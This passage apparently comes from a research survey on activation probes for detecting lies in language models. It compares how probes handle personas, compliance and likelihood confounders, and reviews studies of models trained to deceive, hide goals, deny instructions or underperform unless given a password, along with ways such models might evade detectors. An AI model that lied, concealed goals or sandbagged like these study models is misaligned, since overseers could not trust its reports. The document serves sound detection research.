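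The team used the question only to find the direction. The detector itself scores the prompt to see whether the model is about to misbehave, without asking the model anything. It therefore tests for hidden harmful behaviour, which may involve no false statement. They also found that whether a prompt would trigger such behaviour was very prominent in these models' activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. The same kind of probe scored 0.549, barely above chance, on lies told by role-played characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

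Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted the idea to deception. Their self-description probe uses the question "Are you being deceptive?" and works better in reverse.

A little algebra shows why the sign is hard to predict. Let w be the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" that comes from the words themselves. Let p be the difference between describing oneself as deceptive and describing oneself as honest. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives

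"Are you being deceptive?": w + p

"Are you being honest?": w − p

With only one of these questions, researchers can't tell w from p. If w happened to point away from deception and was larger than p, the probe's results would be reversed. They could also be reversed because a deceptive model would normally deny being deceptive, so the model might represent "Yes" as a candid reply and "No" as a suspect one.

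Asking both questions and subtracting one result from the other cancels the effect of the words and leaves 2p. But p would still contain more than deception, because an assistant that calls itself deceptive is also saying something unusual and, if it has deceived nobody in the conversation, false. Pairs built this way can't separate these properties, however many are used. The "Did you lie?" probe avoids some of the problem because its training data include both confessed and denied lies.

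### Fixing the reply in advance

Researchers can also keep the word constant by writing the reply themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and always sets the reply to "No". Any difference in the activations between honest and deceptive cases must then come from the earlier conversation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported near-perfect results with this question.

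The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The probe's four test scenarios came from *Liars' Bench*. In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender. The two harm-pressure sets contain questions whose answers have dangerous uses, and the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one.

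The table gives AUROC at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (as a share of the model's layers) and one in Gemma-2-27B. The ceiling is the score of a new probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| Test set | Mistral, 20% depth | Mistral, 66% depth | Mistral ceiling, 66% depth | Gemma, 66% depth | Gemma ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
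| Gender Secret | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Harm pressure, wrong choice | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The follow-up probe was close to chance in most cases and strongly inverted in one. Reversing its sign would fix the inverted case, but someone monitoring a new kind of lie wouldn't know to do that. The high ceilings show that the activations in each set contained information that could separate the two groups, but the probe had learned a direction that missed this information or pointed the wrong way.

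The ceilings may overstate how much of that information concerns deception, as with other probes trained on their own test scenario. The study tested only two depths and ran no significance tests. Its results show that appending a question doesn't guarantee transfer, but a broader training set might improve it.

The researchers also tested how the type of lie in the training data affected a different probe, which read the tokens of the original reply. No type worked best in every test. At 20% depth in Mistral, training on exaggerations worked best for Convincing Game, fabrications for the wrong choices, and omissions for the denials of knowledge. At 66% depth, fabrications worked best for Convincing Game and omissions for both harm-pressure sets. For Gender Secret, leaving out DolusChat worked best at both depths. Training on all three types together was never best.

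Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data and controlled the replies more carefully. About three quarters of their training examples add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, with all four combinations of answer and reply:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | No |
| Accurate | No | Yes |
| Inaccurate | Yes | Yes |
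| Inaccurate | No | No |

The probe learns to detect whether the final reply is false. "Yes" is true in one row and false in another, so the probe can't rely on the word alone or on the accuracy of the first answer alone, and has to compare the two. In the institute's design, the label instead refers to the first answer, and "Yes" always indicates a lie.

To score a new conversation, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in each reply in turn and calculate

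score("Yes") − score("No")

Suppose the probe scores "Yes" at 0.8 and "No" at 0.3. The difference of 0.5 suggests that "Yes" is the false reply and that the model had lied. If a suspicious topic raised both scores by 0.1, the difference would stay the same. The method also doesn't depend on which reply the model would have chosen, so a lying model can't defeat it just by saying "Yes".

### What the activations add to the spoken answer

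Simply asking a model about its statements works better than one might expect. Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in five settings. In one, the model gave wrong answers when the user seemed to intend harm. In another, it followed a coded instruction and denied knowing about the instruction. The others used a model that did worse at maths unless given a password, a model with a hidden goal, and role-plays from MASK. The researchers had trained three of the models to lie or conceal something.

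The same model read each conversation, quoted in a new prompt, and rated from 1 to 100 whether the assistant had said anything factually inaccurate. These ratings had an average AUROC of 0.82, without any probe. The method resembles the verbal rating that Zou and colleagues' vectors outperformed on TruthfulQA, except that here the model was judging its own lies.

Quoting the conversation in a new prompt worked better than asking a follow-up question within it, possibly because a new prompt removes some of the pressure that led to the lie. Wang and colleagues also found that training a model to lie didn't reliably make it misjudge those lies in a separate context. But they didn't try hard to create models that would defend a lie consistently, and such a model could defeat this method. Additional training on examples of honest confessions, combined with a prompt asking for honesty, raised the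 average AUROC to 0.88.

Wang and colleagues had less success with activations. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.696 on role-play lies, compared with the 0.964 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported with Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token raised the best score to 0.816. Adding a follow-up question didn't help overall, but that result is hard to interpret because, by their description, they filled in the correct "Yes" or "No" for each example, which should have given the answer away. Their probes also did poorly on the model with a hidden goal, and they stopped working on them before testing all five settings, so there is no probe average to compare with the 0.82.

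*Did you lie?* compares a model's output with its activations more directly. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76 when the institute's unrelated-questions detector used activations instead of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The institute read the activations at only one fixed layer, so another layer might have given better results.

Reading activations should help most when a model consistently denies the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, so the denial didn't reveal which model was lying. Their most complex probe, a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold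 chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This is the best evidence that activations can reveal a lie that can't be detected from the words alone. The two groups came from different models, so some other effect of the models' training could have contributed to the difference in scores. But the probe was not trained on either model's denials, so it couldn't simply have learned to tell the two models apart.

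## Controlled tests that separate truth from compliance, likelihood and persona

A probe can look like a good lie detector when it has only learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying. In most of the data described so far, a false reply also breaks a request for honesty, is improbable text, or follows a prompt that gave the model a reason to lie. To find out whether a probe responds to falsehood or to one of these other properties, researchers need examples in which one is present without the other. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has the widest set of such tests and applies them to eight earlier probes.

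### Personas that deny the facts

The main test uses role-play, with system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality. Five are real types of people, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, including a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, including an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Most prompts are one short sentence, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They describe the persona but don't tell the model how to answer any question.

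Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions that it would get wrong. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave a correct answer as the assistant and a clearly wrong one as the persona. That left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, which one of the researchers checked by hand.

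They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to establish this belief. By this definition, the model playing the flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it.

In this version of the test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same persona prompt and only the answer differs. In the earlier two-feature example, t then varies while d stays the same, so a vector that measured only d would have an AUROC of 0.5.

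### Three sets that reverse a confounder

The shared persona prompt also makes the true answer less probable than the false one and contrary to the model's instructions. The researchers built three smaller sets to examine such influences separately, with truth conflicting with a different confounder in each.

The likelihood set (200 examples) is a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After 16 rounds, most of them answered incorrectly, the model assigns an average log-likelihood of −0.001 to the false answer and −4.383 to the true one, or probabilities of about 99.9% and 1.2%. In the original persona data, by contrast, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 83.1% of pairs.

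In the persona-belief set (200 examples), the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. One character, Nora, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither "42" nor "13" breaks an instruction.

The compliance set (400 examples) consists of simple sums whose answers must be given in a certain kind of bracket. When the sum is 7 + 6 and the answer must be in square brackets, the two replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. Other examples require round brackets, so a probe can't succeed by always scoring one kind of bracket higher.

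The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones. The two persona columns average over the 15 personas. The truth probe appears twice because the researchers also adapted it to chat format.

| Probe | Type of extraction | Personas, own prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
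| Zou and colleagues' honesty vector | Task-based, instructed | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Apollo probe | Task-based, instructed | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive | Task-based | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat | Task-based, same prompt for both replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Truth probe, bare statements | Statement reading | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
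| Truth probe, chat format | Statement reading | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?" | Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | Single question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | Single question | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Statement reading plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

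None of these probes uses the original rating prompt, "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The truth probes use examples that vary in a similar way, and the "Did you lie?" probe also asks for a judgement, but the results can't show how well concept-prompted extraction would have done.

### What happens when both answers share a prompt

Most of the earlier probes did well when each answer kept its own prompt, but their scores diverged when the answers shared one. The Apollo probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. We would expect roughly this drop from a probe that detects the kind of prompt the model received and uses little information from the answer.

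Zou and colleagues' honesty vector performs much better, at 0.824, although it comes from the same factual statements and nearly the same instructions. The two probes differ in one word of the instruction ("untruthful" versus "dishonest"), the fitting method (PCA versus logistic regression) and the layer (34 versus 22). Because all three differ at once, we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered.

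The advantage may not reflect a better representation of truth. On Gemma 3, the honesty vector's score drops from 0.982 to 0.201 when the answers share a persona prompt, while the Apollo probe scores 0.613. On Gemma 4, the two score 0.547 and 0.607. The Llama result also looks odd compared with a control experiment in which both answers followed the helpful-assistant prompt. The true answer in that control is also the more probable and the more compliant one, so the task should be easy, yet the honesty vector scores only 0.602.

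Seven of the nine earlier probes did better under the assistant prompt than under the persona prompt. The Apollo probe rose to 0.819, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The other failures therefore can't be explained simply by answers being placed in a context that didn't produce them, and the persona prompt itself must cause much of the failure.

For the "Did you lie?" probe, one possible reason is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. A model playing a flat-earther that has just said the Earth is round might well admit to lying. The probe reads the activation of that reply, so it could mark the true answer as the false one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

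The chat-format truth probe's score barely changes on Llama, from 0.899 to 0.885, but it is much lower on the other models, at 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4 under the shared prompt. The role-play probe is steadier, scoring between 0.751 and 0.838 on the three models. The DolusChat probe is the best of the earlier ones, at 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955.

### DolusChat as training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built it to study what happens when a lie detector helps label a model's training data. In one example, the system prompt makes the model an assistant for an entertainment app and includes a log entry about the app recommending unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual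 has happened, one reply reports the incident and the other says nothing unusual happened.

Unlike in instructed pairs, both replies follow the same prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to predict the label. The DolusChat probe's success under a shared persona prompt is therefore good evidence that the arrangement of the training pairs matters, and that task-based extraction can produce a probe that doesn't depend on the prompt.

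The persona prompts contain no facts about the Moon landing or the shape of the Earth, so on those questions the probe must be using something the model learned elsewhere. This makes the result more impressive, because a reply in DolusChat counts as deceptive only if it contradicts earlier text, and a probe might therefore learn only to compare the reply with the prompt.

The dataset has its own confounders. Other models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote the replies, so none of the lies are on-policy for the models in the persona test. Cundy and Gleave also found that their detector relied partly on the reply's syntax. In the app example, the truthful reply starts with "Yes" and the deceptive one with "No". If concealment often takes the form of a denial, a probe could learn to flag denials.

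Training on DolusChat doesn't protect against the compliance confounder either. The probe's AUROC on the compliance set is 0.032 for Llama, 0.355 for Gemma 4 and 0.989 for Gemma 3. The same training examples evidently produce different directions in different models, so a test on one model is weak evidence of how the method will behave on another.

### Why every earlier probe failed the compliance test

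On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes have an AUROC below 0.4 on the compliance set. The ninth, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, reaches 0.956, but it is generally inverted, scoring 0.196 on the personas with their own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief. Reversing its sign would improve those two scores but lower its compliance score to 0.044, below 0.4 like the others.

These scores mean that the probes rate "[11]" as more honest than "(13)". They don't mean that the probes contain no information about truth. With t for truth and c for compliance, each 1 or −1 as before, suppose a probe's score is

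a·t + b·c

where a and b are positive weights. In ordinary data, where true answers also comply, c equals t and the score is (a + b)t, so the probe ranks every true answer above every false one. In the compliance set, c equals −t and the score becomes (a − b)t. If b is even slightly larger than a, the order reverses completely. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, true answers score −0.1 and false ones 0.1, giving an AUROC of 0, although nearly half of the probe's weight is on truth. Real activations contain noise, which would move the figure towards 0.5.

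By the same algebra, a probe can get a perfect AUROC on this set and still depend heavily on compliance, for example with a = 1.1 and b = 1. Such a probe could fail on an answer that is only weakly represented as true but strongly violates an instruction.

High scores on the likelihood set also call for some caution, because each question includes its correct answer, labelled as the factual assessment. A probe could score well by comparing the reply with this label, without using any knowledge of prime numbers. But comparing a reply with its prompt isn't enough by itself, or the DolusChat probe would have scored above 0.639.

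### A repair using forced-opposite questions

The researchers then trained a new probe on data meant to break these correlations. Two thirds of the data consists of plain factual statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, half affirmative and half negated, presented as the model's replies to a request to state a fact. The rest consists of forced-opposite questions. A system prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers included both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled "Yes" as honest because it is correct.

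In these forced-opposite examples, the false answer follows the instruction and receives over 99% of the probability that the model divides between the two answers. In the factual statements, the true answer follows the instruction. To classify both kinds correctly, a probe needs both a + b and a − b to be positive, so the weight on truth (a) has to exceed the weight on compliance (b).

This is also why the new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder sets are unsurprising. The compliance set requires a − b to be positive, as the training data did, and the likelihood set reverses a correlation that the training data also reversed. The researchers acknowledge this. The persona scores (0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with a shared one) are better evidence because the training data contain no personas. With a shared prompt, the new probe also scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on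 Gemma 4.

In an ablation that changed one component at a time, the choice of token accounted for most of the improvement on personas, and the forced-opposite questions accounted for all of the improvement on compliance. The original truth probe, which reads the last token of a bare statement, scored 0.607 with a shared persona. Reading the marker at the end of the model's turn instead raised this to 0.898. Putting the training statements in chat format didn't help on the personas (0.885), though it did help on the likelihood and persona-belief sets. Adding the forced-opposite questions then raised the persona score to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

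The new probe is least accurate on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books is 0.693 under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that novels and fan writing describe fictional worlds so fully that a model's facts about them become entangled with its facts about the real world.

Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 on personas with a shared prompt, so something other than these three properties must be causing its errors. The tests also cover only single questions and personas created by a prompt, and a model that drifts into a persona over a long conversation might behave differently.

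### Is a persona's falsehood a lie?

One can object that the persona test doesn't involve lying. An actor who plays a flat-earther deceives nobody, and the user who typed the persona prompt presumably wants an answer in character. A probe that detects an intent to mislead should therefore give both answers under the shared prompt the same score, and an AUROC of 0.5 would be correct. A real flat-earther who said that the Earth is round would be lying, so a detector that followed the character's beliefs would be right to rank the answers backwards.

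The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, since someone who reads that the Moon landing was fake receives the same misinformation whether the model meant to deceive or was playing a part. That is a sensible reason to want a detector for such statements, but not all of them are lies in the usual sense. The test measures whether a probe can find what the model otherwise treats as true.

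Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) conclude in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that prompting a persona changes what a model says but has little effect on its representation of truth. They used truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played historical figures such as Darwin. For each figure, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

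Role-play had some effect on the probe scores. When the model was prompted to play a persona, falsehoods the persona would have accepted scored higher than those it would have rejected, for all 15 personas tested. But even after additional training on in-character answers, the accepted falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, and the model stood by them only 14.2% of the time when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have made them itself.

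Some kinds of training go further. In a model that became broadly harmful after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way towards true ones. The model defended false claims 56% of the time. A definition based on default belief is hard to apply here, because training may have changed the default belief along with the answers.

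The objection explains only some of the probes' failures. The Apollo probe's 0.438 under a shared prompt might be acceptable for a detector of intent, but its 0.862 with separate prompts would not be, because it gives the role-played answers higher dishonesty scores than the assistant's even though, on this view, neither is deceptive. The "Did you lie?" probe's 0.328 could mean that it tracks the character's beliefs, but a probe that did so would have scored near 0 on the set where Nora privately holds a false belief, and this one scored 0.993.

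The objection doesn't explain the compliance test results either. An assistant that writes "(13)" in the wrong brackets isn't trying to mislead anyone, and neither is one that follows the format but gets the sum wrong. A detector of intent shouldn't distinguish between them. But the instructed probes scored 0.069 and 0.170, so they responded strongly to something other than truth or intent.

### Detecting the prompt instead of the lie

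Models don't always lie when told to, which gives researchers another way to separate the instruction to lie from the act of lying. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under prompts that called for honest or deliberately false answers. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly anyway. Kumar split the test examples by whether the model had lied and scored the two groups separately.

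The probe couldn't distinguish successful lies from correct answers that the model gave despite an instruction to lie. Its AUROC was 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27-billion-parameter model. This real probe made the same error as the honesty vector in the two-feature example, which wrongly flagged a true answer given under an instruction to lie. The probe might still be useful for detecting that a model is operating under deceptive instructions. Kumar thinks it is more likely to be detecting the prompt than an intent to deceive, but doesn't rule out the latter.

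The same paper tested whether the probes simply detect uncertainty. A model that is lying might spread its probability over more possible words, which would raise the entropy of its output. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in either direction. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain reduced the AUROC by at most 0.004, so entropy doesn't account for the probes' success.

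Changes of style had a much greater effect. When prompts asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot, the probe's mean AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. Kumar attributes this drop entirely to narrow training data, because a probe trained on some of the styles reached 0.983 on the others.

That conclusion seems too strong. The experiment with varied styles used layer 34, whereas the original test used layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without added styles already averaged about 0.92 over the same eight styles. Most of the recovery in the larger model therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied training data added a smaller improvement.

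### False alarms on ordinary text

These tests all compare true answers with false ones, so they can't measure how a detector behaves when a model is doing something else. An independent reimplementation of Zou and colleagues' lie detector on Mistral-7B was trained on honest and dishonest versions of factual statements. It was good at catching lies that a user had asked for, but it also fired when the model wrote fiction, produced correct code or solved simple reasoning problems correctly.

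Small changes in wording could trigger the detector. It responded more strongly to a function that printed "do as i say" than to one that printed "hello world", and to a subtraction problem about invented "qubiots" than to the same problem about dollars. It also flagged "No" but not "Yes" as an answer to "Do you like dogs?" A detector of unfamiliar or negative text would show this pattern and would raise constant alarms in normal use.

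Adding fiction to the training data as examples of honest text stopped the false alarms on fiction, but only when logistic regression replaced PCA. PCA presumably picked up the large stylistic difference between stories and lies. The improvement didn't extend to code and reasoning, so each kind of harmless text might need its own examples. The problem also varied between models. A detector for Phi-3 raised few false alarms on fiction or code, but it missed invented answers that the Mistral detector caught.

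The same work directly compared the two extraction methods, which is rare. Vectors from rating prompts were much worse than vectors from instructions at separating requested lies from requested facts, and tended to react weakly to everything. This result favours task-based extraction, but the comparison was an informal trial of a few prompts without published error rates. The test lies also came from explicit requests, which suits a probe trained on instructions.

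### When the true answer is also the expected one

Compliance can mislead a probe even if researchers train it only on honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt tells the model whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes every time, so no letter always means 1.

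With an ally, the expected answer always matches the true value, so conversations with allies can't show which of the two a probe has learned. With a rival, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that ranks rival conversations by the true value with an AUROC of A ranks them by the expected answer with an AUROC of 1 − A.

The researcher rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it deceived the rival every time. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

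This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and some of them were labelled examples of deception, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating truth from the expected answer. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may just be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The true value was unreadable up to layer 16 and perfectly readable in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model deceived rivals reliably in that version.

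The wording of a prompt can also produce misleadingly low scores. The researcher gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions to mislead rivals and trained a fixed probe on one of these prompts. For each of the other 14, the researcher compared the fixed probe with a new one trained on that prompt's conversations with allies. With rivals, the new probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed probe from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the fixed probe scored 0.986, even though both classified every held-out honest conversation with allies correctly.

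The researcher also used the game to directly test probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions. The test included only cases where the model had received the dishonest instruction, and checked whether the probes could distinguish cases where the model obeyed from cases where it didn't. Only two of the five wordings tested had enough cases of both. The AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so these probes didn't consistently identify the actual lies.

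Training on both allies and rivals resembles the forced-opposite repair, since each adds examples in which the true answer differs from the expected one. The game-based method needs labelled conversations in which the model has a reason to deceive, and these may not be available for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving. Forced-opposite questions are easier to obtain because researchers write the instruction and supply both answers themselves. The probe trained on these questions has done well on personas, but its developers didn't test it on models that had learned to deceive through training.

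## Whether the two methods find the same direction

In the controlled tests, probes trained in different ways made different errors. This may be because their reading vectors point in different directions, which researchers can check by comparing the vectors. No published study appears to have compared the vector from the original rating prompt with the one from the original instruction to be dishonest. The closest evidence comes from comparing plain statements with questions about them, honest with deceptive instructions, and falsehoods with flattery.

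### Cosine similarity and its baselines

The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v align is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A cosine is high or low relative to what chance would produce. Two random directions in n-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 dimensions, which gives about 0.011, far below the cosines that Luikham found between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception. Those cosines rose further when Luikham removed the direction that distinguishes the two settings, so some of the difference between the two deception directions came from the settings themselves.

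This baseline is too easy to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its 8,192-dimensional data. Directions computed from such data will often overlap even if they have nothing to do with truth.

A permutation test estimates how large a cosine could arise by chance. Researchers shuffle the labels, compute directions from the shuffled data and measure their cosine, then repeat this hundreds of times. If the real cosine is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that this threshold was 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the formula for random directions gives 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 would far exceed the random-direction figure but fall short of the permutation threshold. Even a cosine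 above the threshold shows only that the two sets of labels have something in common, which could be a confounder.

### Why different directions can give the same answers

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and a test set contains true statements at (2, 1) and (1, 2) and false ones at (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but both score every true statement above every false one, so each has an AUROC of 1. In a second test set, the true statements are at (2, −1) and (1, −2) and the false ones at (−2, 1) and (−1, 2). The first direction still scores every true statement above every false one, but the second now scores every true statement below every false one. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the AUROC on the first set, because it was the same for both directions.

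Two directions can also have a high cosine and still rank activations differently. Suppose every activation has a third number, always 5. The directions (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, because they share a large third weight. That weight adds 50 to every score and doesn't affect the ranking, so the two directions still disagree completely on the second set.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how the test data vary:

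cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test examples. In the example above, it is 0.8 on the first set and −0.8 on the second, whether or not the constant third number is included.

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same strong relationship in eight combinations of models, layers and subject areas, and a much weaker one for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising given that one of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain. Its scores followed the labels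 closely, so any probe that correlates with it will tend to do well too. Training that probe also requires labelled examples from the new domain, so researchers can't use the measure to predict performance on a kind of lie for which they have no examples.

Real models also have perpendicular directions that classify similarly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on all its domains together, removed that probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and all classified well across the domains. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on insider trading. A rating vector and an instruction vector could therefore both track truth even if the cosine between them were 0.

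### Negation and the two-dimensional truth subspace

Part of the case against a single truth direction comes from the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. They concluded that it had learned something that merely accompanied truth in its training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced such failures to two directions. They approximated the activation of each statement as

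μ + t·G + t·p·P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both forms. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

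A probe trained only on affirmative statements always has p = 1 in its data, so it learns the sum G + P. In negated statements, true and false activations differ along G − P instead. Projecting that difference onto the learned direction gives

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe therefore works on negated statements if G is longer than P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones if P is longer.

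Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 over affirmative and negated statements together. On topics left out of training, P had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones.

They then checked how many directions they needed to describe the data. For each topic, they averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false ones, and ran PCA on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. When they included negated statements, they needed two components to explain slightly more than that, and these closely matched G and P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" and German translations didn't produce a prominent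 third component. In the original activations, before averaging, the two components explained only about 10% of the variance, so most of what the model computed about these sentences lay outside these two directions.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variance G and P each explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the balance depends on the layer. At layer 7, P explained about 38% and G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers G explained more than P. By the algebra above, this would explain why their probes reversed negated statements in early layers but not in later ones. They conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, at the layer that Bürger and colleagues happened to study.

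These results are compatible with a general truth direction, but a narrow training set may not isolate it. If G and P are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between G and G + P is 0.71. G and G + P both classify affirmative statements perfectly, but on negated statements G + P falls to chance while G remains perfect. The two methods' reading vectors could likewise share a general component but differ in what the training prompts added.

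Bürger and colleagues also tested whether directions from plain facts could detect lies. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs to make a sale is asked about pests in a house that has termites in only one of the two versions. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. A classifier based on G was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression on the same training data.

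This is evidence that a truth direction can also detect lies told for a reason. An honest agent and a lying one can both deny that there are pests, so the reply alone doesn't reveal the lie. But the prompts with an incentive differ from the others in ways a probe might detect, and the test is small. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional, since other kinds of statement might reveal more directions.

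Using a single direction for truthfulness also means assuming that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which Poulis and colleagues cite for its alternative to two-way probes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed for statements that are neither true nor false and found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not always opposites. When they aren't, a low score on a truthfulness vector may mean that the model represents a statement as false, or only that it doesn't represent it as true.

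### Changing the fit or adding a question

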